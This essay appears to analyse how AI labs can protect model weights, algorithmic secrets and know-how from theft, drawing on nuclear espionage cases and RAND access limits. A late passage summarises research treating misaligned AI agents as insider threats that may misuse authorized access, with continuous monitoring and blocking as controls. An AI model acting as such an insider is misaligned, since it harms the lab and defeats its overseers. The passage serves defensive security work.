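Suppose a country works on a bomb's design and its plutonium at the same time, and the design would take five years and the plutonium four. A stolen design that cuts the design work to two years brings the bomb forward by only one year, because the plutonium still takes four. The Soviet project was badly short of material, and in August 1945 its leaders did not know where their uranium would come from. When Khariton found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, Kurchatov estimated that it saved a year on the first experimental reactor.

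Some of the material Fuchs passed on was wrong. It included early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, which American theorists had found to be wrong by 1950. Soviet scientists kept working on that approach, without success, until early 1954. Fuchs had also given them the idea of radiation implosion, which became central to the American design that worked, but in the late 1940s nobody in either country saw how important it would be. When a spy leaves or stops reporting, the recipients have the laboratory's mistakes but don't get the later corrections. AI labs' research notes presumably contain dead ends too, and a thief who copies them once could waste much computing on methods the lab has since abandoned.

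### Running a stolen model

Weights differ from documents and know-how because they are the finished product. A thief can use a trained model without any of the skill that went into training it. The closest nuclear equivalent would be stealing a bomb, except that the thief can run the model repeatedly, on as many machines as they can supply.

The thief also needs a few other things, including the architecture, meaning how the numbers fit into layers and which operations connect them. People who answered a forum question, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, thought the file would reveal much of this, because it normally lists blocks of numbers with their sizes, often under descriptive names. If the model used a standard activation function, a simple formula applied within its layers, the thief could try the usual candidates one by one. An unusual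 model would be harder. One respondent's guess ran from many person-months to millions of person-years, which is too wide a range to be much use for planning. The respondents also thought that anyone able to steal the weights could probably steal much of the code, and an insider who works with the model may already know its architecture.

The thief also needs inference software, which loads the weights, splits a large model across many chips and handles requests. Public programs work for an ordinary architecture. For an unusual one, the thief has to write some of the software, and if that code is inefficient, the stolen model will need more chips to do the same work.

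Chips are the one thing on the list that a thief cannot copy. A spy agency might need only enough to serve a few hundred analysts, while a company with millions of customers needs far more. In a blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that even a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. Banerjee finds it more plausible that a state would train away the model's safeguards and use it for surveillance or weapons work, sell the file to another government, or use an unreleased model for its own AI research.

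That last use has no nuclear parallel, because a stolen bomb could not help anyone design a better one. A stolen model that is good at AI research might help the thief work out methods that the file doesn't contain. Banerjee expects that without such help, a thief would learn the architecture from the weights but not much else about how the lab made them. The thief might learn more by getting the model to repeat internal company documents, if the lab trained it on them, although a commenter on the post doubted that this would work.

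### Secrets short enough to remember

Fuchs needed a diagram and a detailed description to convey his information about the bomb, but some algorithmic secrets are short enough to mention over lunch. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways an adversary might obtain such secrets, many of which involve no hacking. The specialists they consulted judged that human spying and exploiting weaknesses in a lab's staffing and procedures were highly feasible even for the least capable of five classes of adversary. People can also leak secrets without meaning any harm, through casual conversations, conference talks and social events, which are major risks.

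A remark is useful only to someone who can act on it. The Soviet Union had built up a strong physics community in the 1920s and 1930s, and before the German invasion Khariton and a colleague had calculated for themselves that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235, so Soviet physicists could tell what the stolen reports meant. Similarly, a rival lab that already trains large models has the engineers and code to try a new method within days. A government with plenty of chips but no experienced team would gain much less from the same remark.

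Often the most useful thing to learn is that something works. Stalin turned a modest project into a crash program only after the destruction of Hiroshima showed every government that a bomb was possible. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that later countries could also save resources by concentrating on one material and one design, since they knew that both the uranium gun and the plutonium implosion bomb had worked. An AI lab reveals that an improvement is possible whenever it releases a better model, but it can still hide which method produced it. If a rival has ten candidate methods and can afford one full-sized training run, a colleague's remark that the fourth one worked could be worth more than the code.

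Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection for such secrets, each meant to withstand a more capable adversary than the last. Levels one and two are good ordinary security. At level three, a lab formally classifies its data, divides its network and runs an insider-threat program. Levels four and five involve isolated and shielded facilities, vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication, some of which may be impossible without a government's help. They leave each lab to decide which secrets are worth the trouble. A lab might guard its weights at level four and its algorithmic secrets at level two if it thinks adversaries are more likely to want the weights. But it can't protect its algorithmic secrets while neglecting its weights, because the weights reveal some of those secrets.

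The highest security levels would hamper daily work more if applied to algorithmic secrets than to weights, because researchers can do much of their job without using the weight file but little of it without discussing their methods.

### Know-how that leaves with staff

An AI lab's closest equivalent to a weapons designer's judgment is skill in training large models, such as sensing which data to discard or whether a training run that seems to be going badly will recover. There is less direct evidence for the importance of this skill than in the nuclear case, but other sciences suggest how it would spread. In the 1930s the Berkeley physicists who invented the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, published many papers about it, yet other laboratories often couldn't build one from them. According to Dennis, Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the time, made sure his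 cyclotron would work by hiring a Berkeley graduate.

Some know-how is missing from the documents only because nobody thought to include it. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) describes how Iranian engineers had all the materials they needed for centrifuges and plenty of information about how to build them, yet many of the machines tore themselves apart because technicians had assembled them with bare hands. At 60,000 revolutions a minute or more, a trace of sweat was enough to unbalance a rotor. The engineers eventually found the cause, after losing a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks. A former employee of a working plant could have told them to wear gloves. AI labs must have many equivalents, which a former employee can pass on to a new employer without thinking of them as secrets.

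Carrigan argues that the states that built nuclear weapons rarely got such knowledge by recruiting foreigners. They usually sent their own scientists to train abroad, often in civilian nuclear programs, and employed them when they came home. After the Cold War, the United States feared an exodus of unemployed Soviet weapons scientists and paid for programs to stop them from selling their skills to other countries, but the exodus never came. Its absence is a poor guide for AI companies, because they recruit from one another openly and a researcher can change employers without moving to another country.

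Still, one recruit brings only part of a lab's knowledge. Even Britain's twenty-odd Los Alamos veterans, who came from across the laboratory, could not supply everything between them. A rival that hires one data-cleaning specialist gets that person's part of the work, but it would have to hire much of the team to get the judgment its members exercise together. When several people from one group leave for the same employer, the lab may lose more than the sum of what it would lose from each departure alone.

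Tacit knowledge also gives less protection over time. Dennis uses the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA that once depended on a technician with "golden hands" and is now done by a machine that a laboratory can buy. The same can happen in AI when engineers turn a habit into a script, which makes the skill easier to use and to steal. But bought equipment does not replace all skill. By 1991 Iraq had acquired foreign furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras for its bomb program, yet it still had no finished design, partly because it lacked skilled people.

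Practice costs much less in AI than in nuclear weapons design. Nuclear designers learned from a limited number of expensive explosions that destroyed the nearest instruments, while AI researchers can run many small experiments in a week and record every step. A rival with enough chips should therefore be able to rebuild ordinary training skills faster than Britain rebuilt the skills developed at Los Alamos. The exception is skills learned only in the largest training runs, which remain expensive and rare. The staff who have managed those runs are probably the hardest to replace and the most valuable to a competitor.

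### How long a stolen model stays useful

Bomb designs stayed useful for years. In 1949 the Soviet Union was still copying the design Fuchs had passed to it in 1945. China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design in 1982, sixteen years after testing it, and Pakistani engineers still found it worth several years of work.

AI models probably age much faster, because newer ones soon do the same work for less. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year. The cost after *t* months is then:

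cost after *t* months = starting cost / 13^(*t*/12)

At a 13-fold fall per year, the cost falls about 3.6-fold (the square root of 13) in six months. If work of a certain quality costs a buyer $1 million on the day of the theft, the price of the same work then falls as follows.

| Time since the theft | Fall in cost | Price of the same work |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.6-fold | $277,000 |
| 1 year | 13-fold | $77,000 |
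| 2 years | 169-fold | $5,900 |
| 4 years | about 28,600-fold | $35 |

By this measure, a thief who took as long to use a stolen model as the Soviet Union took to build its bomb would end up with something anyone could buy for almost nothing.

The price is only a rough proxy for what the stolen model is worth, though, partly because prices may fall at different rates for different tasks. If the cost of a good score on a science test fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in 18 months, for example, that would be a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold at the assumed rate.

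The thief's gain also depends on what the thief could get without stealing. As Banerjee points out, stolen weights add little if models that anyone may download are only a couple of months behind the best ones. The weights could then lose their value well before the price table suggests.

In other cases, what a thief gains from a model remains valuable after the model itself becomes cheap. A state that uses a stolen model to break into a rival's networks keeps what it finds there. Banerjee imagines a model, used only inside its lab, that makes AI research five times as fast. A lagging country that stole it and had the chips to run it could use the months before it became obsolete to develop better models of its own. For a lab that cannot guard all its weights equally well, this is a reason to give priority to its unreleased models, and to start guarding them when training begins instead of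 when the product is ready for sale.

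## Deciding who may know what

Once a lab has identified the secrets that would most benefit a thief, it has to decide which of its people may see them. The Manhattan Project's leaders relied on compartmentalization, which limited what several spies could take but hardly hindered Klaus Fuchs. Compartmentalization suits an AI lab's model weights better than its algorithmic secrets.

### How Groves divided the project

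General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, inherited compartmentalization from the civilian committees that had overseen American uranium research since 1940. They had applied it mainly to research, and he extended it to almost everything else. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, employees could learn only what they needed to know, and supervisors divided them into small teams and forbade each team to inspect or discuss the others' work. The Army split up the blueprints of production plants so that no one person learned much about the whole. It also had manufacturers make equipment in one place and assemble it in another, and plant managers divided their orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Only Groves knew about the entire project, according to the Nuclear Museum, and nobody could travel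 between sites without his permission.

The main aim of the Manhattan Project's secrecy was to keep Germany and Japan from learning that the Allies were working on a bomb. The news might have spurred German scientists on, invited sabotage and deprived the Allies of surprise. In *Documents from Restricted Data*, the historian Alex Wellerstein also describes a political motive. The project's leaders feared Congress because it could cut off the money or force a public debate, whereas Germany probably couldn't stop the project by finding out about it. An AI lab has good reason to keep secrets from its rivals, but it should be wary of using secrecy to avoid oversight. Compartments that hide a model's faults from a thief can also hide them from the lab's board.

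### Open discussion inside the fence

At Los Alamos, by contrast, Robert Oppenheimer insisted on free discussion among his staff and accepted that this meant tight controls on their contact with the outside world, as the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* explains. Groves had wanted to run Los Alamos as a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform, but so many of the people Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected that Groves gave way.

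His reason was practical. An implosion bomb works only if the explosives, detonators and plutonium core suit one another, so a new measurement of plutonium could force the explosives group to start again. Nobody could predict whose knowledge would solve a given problem, so nobody could draw up a reliable list of who needed to know what.

In June 1943 Oppenheimer wrote rules for the laboratory that Wellerstein calls a middle ground between the total exchange of information most of the scientists preferred and Groves's compartmentalization. People could read a secret document if it would help them work better, or if knowing its contents would make it easier for them to keep the secret. Group leaders could grant access to particular pieces of information. Division leaders could give anyone with a clearance general access by writing a recommendation, and the library kept a list of who could see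 what. Oppenheimer did not regulate conversation, but he urged people to think before they spoke.

The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium on technical problems. Groves complained that people there discussed too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They settled on admitting the scientific staff but not the technicians. Groves still banned discussion of engineering details from the Chicago reactor laboratory and the Oak Ridge uranium plants, and of production schedules, although the designers badly needed to know the schedules.

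Oppenheimer's openness applied only inside Los Alamos. The Army censored residents' mail, monitored some of their long-distance calls and, until the fall of 1944, let them leave the area only in emergencies. AI researchers go home every evening, often have friends who work for a competitor, and would not accept such restrictions. A lab that copies Oppenheimer's internal openness without similar restrictions therefore takes a larger risk than he did.

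### What the compartments cost and what they prevented

Laboratories needed written agreements to exchange information with each other. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, agreed that Chicago and Los Alamos could exchange only data that would benefit the work at both. They named the people who could exchange it and excluded information about production reactors, weapons and timetables. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to visit Chicago. Within weeks, Oppenheimer and Edward Teller found these channels inadequate. The physicist Edward Condon thought so little of the policy that he left Los Alamos after a month, complaining of having to do an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back".

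Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartments had delayed the bomb by 18 months. He said nobody realized in time that the country could produce enough uranium-235 for a bomb, because the people who knew the relevant facts worked in different compartments. The figure is a guess that nobody can test. The delay also probably came before the Army took over in 1942, so it is poor evidence against Groves's stricter version of the policy. But Szilard did identify a drawback that is easy to overlook, because people who miss a connection this way don't know they have missed it.

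Classified information got out anyway. According to the project's official history, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, security staff handled more than 1,500 cases in which such information had reached unauthorized people, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Most of the 1,500 leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943, for example, several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced their sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. At Los Alamos, night patrols confiscated about thirty documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock up.

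These numbers measure what investigators looked into, not what the Soviet Union received. Some of the espionage suspects must have been innocent, and the investigators learned of the spying at Los Alamos only after the war. For the same reason, their failure to find any German spies is weak evidence that there were none.

Compartments evidently reduced what a badly placed spy could deliver, even though they didn't prevent spying. A scientist at the Berkeley laboratory told Soviet officials about reactors, some chemistry and the newly arrived British scientists. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, had sketches and a part of the bomb's trigger, and he was probably too junior to attend the colloquium. Only physicists inside Los Alamos supplied the design of the whole bomb.

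### Why Fuchs could see so much

Fuchs came to the United States with a group of British scientists and worked first in New York on the theory of gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium. In 1944 he moved to the theoretical division at Los Alamos, where he calculated how an implosion would unfold. He needed to know the size of the core, the arrangement of the explosives and what the experimenters had measured. If Groves had kept any of this from the theorists, they could not have worked out whether the bomb would explode. Fuchs's two jobs also took him across the project's most important boundary, between producing the material and designing the weapon.

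The need-to-know rule gave no protection against Fuchs because he did need to know. Stricter rules might have limited what Ted Hall, a junior physicist with a narrower task, could pass on. That would have helped, because Soviet scientists feared disinformation and, according to the Department of Energy, Hall's material was an important confirmation of what Fuchs gave them.

Every AI lab has people in Fuchs's position, whose work gives them access to many of its secrets. The researchers who plan a large training run have to know which data, architecture and training methods go into it, and the engineers who keep the computers running may be able to read this information too. George Koval had similar access as a radiation-safety technician. A lab cannot cut off these people's access without stopping their work, but it can limit their number, keep a list of them and focus its vetting and monitoring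 on them.

### Using the weights without copying them

Most people who work with a model need its answers, or measurements of how it behaves, and have no use for a copy of the file. Much of the advice in *Securing AI Model Weights*, the study by Nevo and colleagues, depends on this. For the study, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The study defines five security levels according to the attackers that each should stop, from amateurs at level one to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level five. Insiders come in at level three, together with criminal hackers and industrial spies. At that level, RAND suggested these limits on the number of people with each kind of access:

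| Kind of access to the weights | Most people allowed |
|---|---|
| Running any code on them, with a quota on the data taken out | 100 |
| Working with them freely on an isolated network | 50 |
| Making copies | 20 |

Everyone else would use the weights only through a secured interface, a program that runs the model and returns the result but not the weights themselves. Researchers who need more freedom would run their own code under a quota. Those who need complete freedom would work on a network with no outside connections, in a room where security staff stop anyone from carrying storage devices in or out.

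The quotas have to be much smaller than they would be if a thief needed the whole file. A copy that stores each weight in only 4 bits still performs decently, and RAND warned that even a quarter of some models might be dangerous. A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each takes up 2,000 gigabytes. A 4-bit copy takes up 500, and a quarter of that is 125 gigabytes, one-sixteenth of the original. If each account could take out one gigabyte a month, a thief with one account would need more than ten years to collect that much. An intruder who controlled fifty accounts would need two and a half months, which is why RAND wanted to limit the number of accounts as well as the quota.

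The same arithmetic raises doubts about one of RAND's stricter proposals. At level four, the hardware would limit all data leaving the protected system each year to a small share of the weights' size, such as 5 percent. At that rate, a thief who could use the whole allowance would have one-sixteenth of the model (6.25 percent), a dangerous part, in fifteen months. RAND acknowledged that the threshold needed more research.

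The experts disagreed about how few people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Cutting access is difficult partly because many popular tools for debugging a model, or for studying how it works inside, require full access to the weights. Researchers would have to rewrite these tools or move to the isolated network. The experts were relying on judgment, since nobody had data on how thefts of weights vary with the number of people who have access.

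RAND's advice is more than two years old, and labs have adopted parts of it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI require more than one person to approve access to their weights, and both restrict outgoing data. Neither seems to have said publicly how many people can copy a model, so outsiders can't compare either lab with the limits in the table.

RAND also recommended that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code, and that a senior executive be among those who approve each full copy of the weights. If one employee in a thousand were a spy, the chance that a randomly chosen pair were both spies would be about one in a million. But a thief needs only an honest colleague who is busy and believes the reason given. Fuchs would have had an excellent reason for nearly every request. Two-person approval works best against employees who can't explain why they want the file, and only if the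 approver is willing to refuse.

### How much a shorter list helps

Suppose that each person with access to a secret has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in any one year, independently of everyone else. The chance that at least one of *n* people leaks it is then:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*

The rate is invented, but it shows how quickly small individual risks add up.

| People with access | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in five years |
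|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 10% |
| 50 | 5% | 22% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% |

Real employees don't leak independently, because they work under the same managers, hear the same rumors and sometimes leave together. Suppose that nobody leaks in nine years out of ten, but that in the tenth a bitter dispute raises everyone's chance to 1 percent. The average risk per person is still 0.1 percent a year. Yet with 1,000 people, the chance of at least one leak in a randomly chosen year is about 10 percent, compared with 63 percent if leaks were independent, and the bad year brings around ten leaks. A lab in that situation should watch for the bad year and perhaps tighten access during layoffs or after a public quarrel over its direction.

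Assuming independence also leaves out the adversary's reaction. If only 50 people can copy the weights, a foreign intelligence service knows it has to recruit one of those 50 and can spend more effort on each. If that raised the risk per person tenfold, to 1 percent, the chance of a leak in a year would be 39 percent instead of 5 percent. Cutting the list would still help, but by much less than the table suggests, and the people left on it would need more protection than before.

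### Code, chat and meeting rooms

Algorithmic secrets are harder to confine than weights. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company stored most of its code in a single shared repository. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting service GitHub and the messaging service Slack. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one contains neither all its code nor the weights.

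A lab with a shared repository cannot fix this just by adding approvals. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) explains that GitHub grants read access to a whole repository, not to individual folders. A lab can require colleagues to review every change, but anyone with access can still read everything. If two projects need different readers, their code has to go in different repositories.

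The size and complexity of a shared repository may once have given some protection, because an intruder could spend weeks looking for the valuable parts. AI coding agents can now search it far faster, and they often use an employee's permissions. An expert whom Plumb interviewed advised companies to give each agent its own identity, with short-lived credentials and access to as few repositories as possible. Internal chatbots raise the same problem. According to a court filing cited by AsiaOne, Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room, used the company's own AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. A lab should make sure such tools can retrieve only what the person asking is allowed to read.

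Labs have also begun to divide their offices. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that OpenAI walls off parts of its premises with "tented spaces" and turnstiles and keeps its public and private meeting rooms in separate areas. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk.

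A separate building is more like Los Alamos than Groves's plants, since it lets a team talk freely while keeping most colleagues out. It should reduce careless talk and make it harder to hide a recorder, but it doesn't stop a team member from repeating a method elsewhere. After the war, Britain's signals intelligence agency similarly kept far fewer internal compartments than its wartime predecessor at Bletchley Park and relied on vetting instead. An AI lab that wants the same openness inside a team has to be correspondingly careful about whom it admits.

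Competition makes labs reluctant to accept delays. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Some of the staff who had warned OpenAI's leaders about security concluded that management cared more about keeping up with rivals. OpenAI has since given security more priority. In August 2026 an executive reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. Groves was in a race too, and he held that every security decision had to serve the completion of the bomb. By that standard, a lab should compartmentalize only the methods for which the expected loss from theft is greater than the loss from slower research.

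### Signs that compartments are too loose or too tight

Compartments are too loose if nobody at the lab can quickly find out who can read a particular secret. Other signs are that people keep their access after changing teams or that reviewers approve every request. The security team can test the compartments by logging in with a typical new employee's permissions and spending an afternoon searching for the lab's most valuable methods, using whatever AI tools that employee would have.

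When compartments are too tight, teams repeat experiments that have already failed elsewhere in the company, and decisions wait for the one executive who has to approve every exception. Safety researchers may be unable to get the details of a model they are supposed to evaluate. The most worrying sign is staff working around the rules, for example by sending files through personal accounts because the official route takes too long. The secret is then less safe than before, and the lab no longer knows who has it. Szilard noticed something similar in the Manhattan Project, where he said "significant matters gradually leak through anyway".

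A lab can guard its offices closely while leaving its code open to every engineer. It can find such gaps by listing every place where someone could learn one valuable method, such as the repository, the chat channel and the meeting where the team discusses its results. Strict control of one place achieves little if the same employee can learn the method in another.

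## Controlling contractors, suppliers and other outside holders of access

Many of the people who can reach a lab's secrets work for another company, where the lab's access rules may not apply. URENCO, the company whose centrifuge technology A. Q. Khan took to Pakistan, never employed him directly, and its owners knew very little about him.

### The companies between Khan and URENCO

The Netherlands, Britain and West Germany founded URENCO in 1971 to enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges. The Dutch partner, Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), had a plant at Almelo and gave some of its research to contractors. One of them was Werkspoor Amsterdam, according to a book by David Albright. A Werkspoor laboratory called FDO hired Khan in May 1972. FDO, Werkspoor and UCN thus stood between Khan and URENCO, and each could assume that somebody else had checked him.

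The Dutch authorities checked Khan, but only lightly. According to Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*, he claimed on a questionnaire that he would soon become a Dutch citizen and listed his South African wife as Dutch. The three governments also barred anyone from a fourth country from seeing confidential centrifuge information without the express agreement of their joint committee. In a parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard (1979), the British energy minister Norman Lamont said that nobody had ever asked the committee about Khan. A security officer had to retire over the omission, according to a British government file summarized in *Part 1* (2021), the first of a series of posts on the Khan affair.

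The British file gives two conflicting accounts of Khan's clearance. According to one page, he was cleared only to "restricted", a low level, and received secret documents because of a misunderstanding. According to another, he was cleared to "secret", but without the committee's consent. On either account, he should not have seen URENCO's secret documents.

Khan's employer, FDO, let him visit Almelo repeatedly without official clearance, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). In late 1974 UCN asked him to translate documents about two advanced German centrifuges, and he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. People at the plant noticed him carrying a writing pad in the production area. He took documents home, where his wife helped with the translation. UCN was responsible for supervising him at the plant, and FDO for what he did with its papers, but each treated him as a trusted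 colleague of the other.

The British file contains no sign that Khan joined FDO intending to steal anything, so even a thorough investigation in 1972 might have cleared him, and nobody reviewed the decision later. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and in September, a few months before the translation job, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services.

The Dutch have never settled exactly what Khan took. In 2006 a minister told the lower house of the Dutch parliament that Khan had probably taken no blueprints but had taken contacts with URENCO's suppliers and knowledge about them. But Kernenergie in Nederland (2005) quotes a secret 1979 government report which concluded that Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge FDO had. Frank Slijper's *Project Butter Factory* (2007) adds that Pakistan based its faster second centrifuge on one of the German machines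 whose documents Khan had translated. Pakistan probably could not have done that with knowledge of suppliers alone.

But the list was valuable too, because Pakistan had little industry of its own and Khan knew which European firms made the parts it needed. Pakistan later bought 6,200 steel tubes, as well as inverters, which control the speed of a centrifuge's motor.

### Warnings that threatened the contractor

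FDO moved Khan to other work in 1975, after his behavior at a nuclear trade fair in Basel and other incidents aroused suspicion, but it was much less willing to find out what he had already learned.

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, had gone through a security investigation himself before he could handle centrifuge information. According to Ministerie van BZK's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo from the Dutch interior ministry, Khan asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. Veerman telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously and spoke to a director's secretary, then called again when nothing seemed to happen. In 1976 he raised the subject with his supervisor, but only in general terms, because the supervisor was on good terms with Khan. He gave the parent company's management a specific account that September, months after Khan had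 left the country. (Veerman later told the police that he had warned his superiors while Khan was still at FDO, and the surviving records don't resolve the difference.)

In 1977 Veerman showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of secret material. Veerman said a director told him that the letter would be dangerous for FDO if the police found it, and that it would be better to burn it. FDO dismissed him in 1978, citing a shortage of work. In 1986 the national ombudsman ruled that his talks with the security service were not the direct cause of his dismissal, but the Dutch whistleblowers' authority later found it plausible that his warnings were connected with it.

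FDO's interests differed from URENCO's, because FDO could lose its contract by admitting that a spy in its laboratory had put URENCO's technology at risk. The Dutch government similarly withheld news of the breach from its partners, and did not report it to the joint committee until long after it happened. Tam Dalyell, the member of parliament who had called the debate, suggested that with earlier notice the British might have realized why Pakistan wanted inverters. Britain did not restrict inverter exports until late 1978.

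UCN also handled a contractor's warning badly. Khan's friend Henk Slebos was commercial director of another subcontractor, which dismissed him in 1976 after URENCO's managers had complained three times about his curiosity. Slijper reports that Slebos later invited his former boss, Nico Zondag, on a trip to Pakistan, and had a suitcase containing drawings of centrifuge parts. Zondag told UCN's security staff, who he remembers replying, "Why don't you go with him to Pakistan and grab his suitcase?"

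After reviewing the affair in 1979, the joint committee decided that its rules had been adequate in principle. The three governments had agreed on common standards but left each country to enforce them, so the committee asked for regular reports on whether the standards were being followed.

### The archivist at Los Alamos

Los Alamos had a similar chain of employers in 2006. The Department of Energy was responsible for the nuclear secrets, a private company ran the laboratory, and that company used a subcontractor to scan old weapons documents into an electronic archive. Jessica Quintana, who was in her early twenties, was one of the subcontractor's archivists.

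On July 27, 2006, Quintana printed classified pages in a secure room, copied other files to a thumb drive and took everything home in a backpack, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National Laboratory Contractor Pleads Guilty to Removing Classified Information* (2007). The material stayed there for nearly twelve weeks. Police found it only because neighbors had reported a fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Breach at lab called significant*. Officers found a man wanted for violating probation hiding in her trailer, searched the trailer and seized the drive. Quintana had wanted to catch up on her work, according to Swartz, in *Ex-Los Alamos archivist sentenced*, and received two years' probation.

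She needed very little skill. *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*, by the Energy Department's inspector general, Friedman, found that she could use a classified printer although her job was only to scan and index. The room was so noisy that her colleagues could not hear the printer running. In 1999 the energy secretary had ordered the laboratory to make it physically impossible to copy classified files to unclassified devices, but nobody had disabled the ports on the computers in that room. Los Alamos had bought locking racks for such computers but decided that a rack inside a vault didn't need a lock. Friedman thought that locking the racks would most likely have stopped the copying.

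The people responsible for supervising the subcontractor rarely saw it at work. The network's security officer had about 150 users spread over 22 square miles, seldom visited the room and did not know that the scanning project existed. At the federal office that oversaw the laboratory, the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff reviewed its classified systems. They approved security plans on paper but had no time to check whether the rooms matched them. A more detailed federal inspection, due every two years, had not taken place for about four. The subcontract required the firm to supply scanners, although federal policy prohibited connecting privately owned equipment to the classified network. Whoever wrote the contract had evidently not checked it against the security rules.

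Quintana's case shows how much a contractor could remove unnoticed from a laboratory that had spent tens of millions of dollars on better security. She was not a spy, so her case offers little evidence about how a foreign service would recruit a contractor.

### Why more employers can mean less checking

URENCO and the Department of Energy both relied on another employer to vet and supervise the people who handled their secrets. Several layers of employers give more protection than one if each makes its own check. Suppose the owner, a contractor and a subcontractor all vet new workers, and each would miss 30 percent of the people it should stop. If the three checks are independent, 2.7 percent of those people get through (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the second and third employers only confirm that the first did a check, 30 percent get through.

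Khan and Quintana also had jobs that seemed clerical. Translating and scanning require no authority over a project, so it was natural to give the work to outsiders, even though a translator has to read every page and someone who scans an archive handles all of it.

### Who else can reach a lab's secrets

AI labs depend on many outside firms. The table lists the main kinds, what their staff may be able to reach, and what the lab has to trust each firm to do.

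| Outside holder | Possible access | What the lab relies on it to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and data-center operators | Machines that store and run the weights | Vet technicians and record who works on which machine |
| Chip and software suppliers | Code that runs on those machines, including updates | Keep hostile code out of its products |
| Data-labeling firms | Training examples, instructions and answers from unreleased models | Supervise large and changing workforces |
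| Outside evaluators | Unreleased models and sometimes internal documents | Protect accounts and unpublished findings |
| Security contractors | Offices, camera footage and lists of known weaknesses | Vet guards and testers |

The Khan case applies least directly to the data-center operators. A translator has to read the documents, but a technician can replace a broken server without reading the data on it, so that data can stay encrypted. Some AI chips can also keep data encrypted while they process it, which makes it harder for the operator's staff to copy the weights. A lab that uses these protections well relies less on the operator to hire trustworthy people, but it still has to trust the chip's designer and needs the operator to keep intruders away from the hardware.

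Data-labeling firms are closer to FDO. They pay people to write, rate or correct the examples a model learns from, and those people have to see the material to do the job. Their instructions also reveal what a lab is trying to improve and how it defines a good answer, which may be an algorithmic secret. Many of these firms work for several competing labs. A worker who moves between clients' projects could take that knowledge along without copying a file, much as Khan took the names of suppliers.

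In June 2025 Business Insider reported that the labeling firm Scale AI had kept training documents for Google, Meta and xAI, some of them marked confidential, in online files that anyone with the link could open. That November, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had obtained the names and email addresses of some of its business customers from Mixpanel, a company that analyzed traffic on one of OpenAI's websites. Neither incident exposed model weights, but the Scale AI case is more relevant because the files contained training material.

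AI agents now have staff-like access too, and may come from another company. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that government agencies should treat the models they use as possible insiders, because an insider is anything with authorized access that can do harm, whether or not it means to. Existing insider programs mostly refer to "a person" and so may not cover software. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, blocking harmful actions and deciding in advance what behavior should end its access. They acknowledge that misbehavior in contrived tests does not prove that a model will misbehave in ordinary use. But their claim that the risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human insiders goes too far. A lab can run the same agent through a thousand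 tempting situations before giving it access, which it cannot do with a contractor, but any flaw in the agent will be present in every copy.

### Reducing the reliance on others

The surest remedy is to use fewer vendors or give each one less access. Quintana didn't need a printer or an open port to scan documents. A labeling firm can often rate answers without knowing which model wrote them. Bringing work in-house helps only if the lab supervises its own staff better than the vendor did. It is also a poor reason to drop outside evaluators, because labs hire them for their independence.

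For the access that remains, vetting should depend on what people can reach, not on who employs them. A contract technician who can copy weights needs the same scrutiny as an employee who can. A lab cannot investigate thousands of labelers that closely, so it should keep its most valuable secrets out of their work. It should also ask what a vendor's check was meant to find. Dutch officials assumed that anyone with a security clearance could safely see centrifuge technology, but the clearance system had not been designed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Similarly, a criminal-record check at a data center may not be designed to find people who would steal a lab's secrets.

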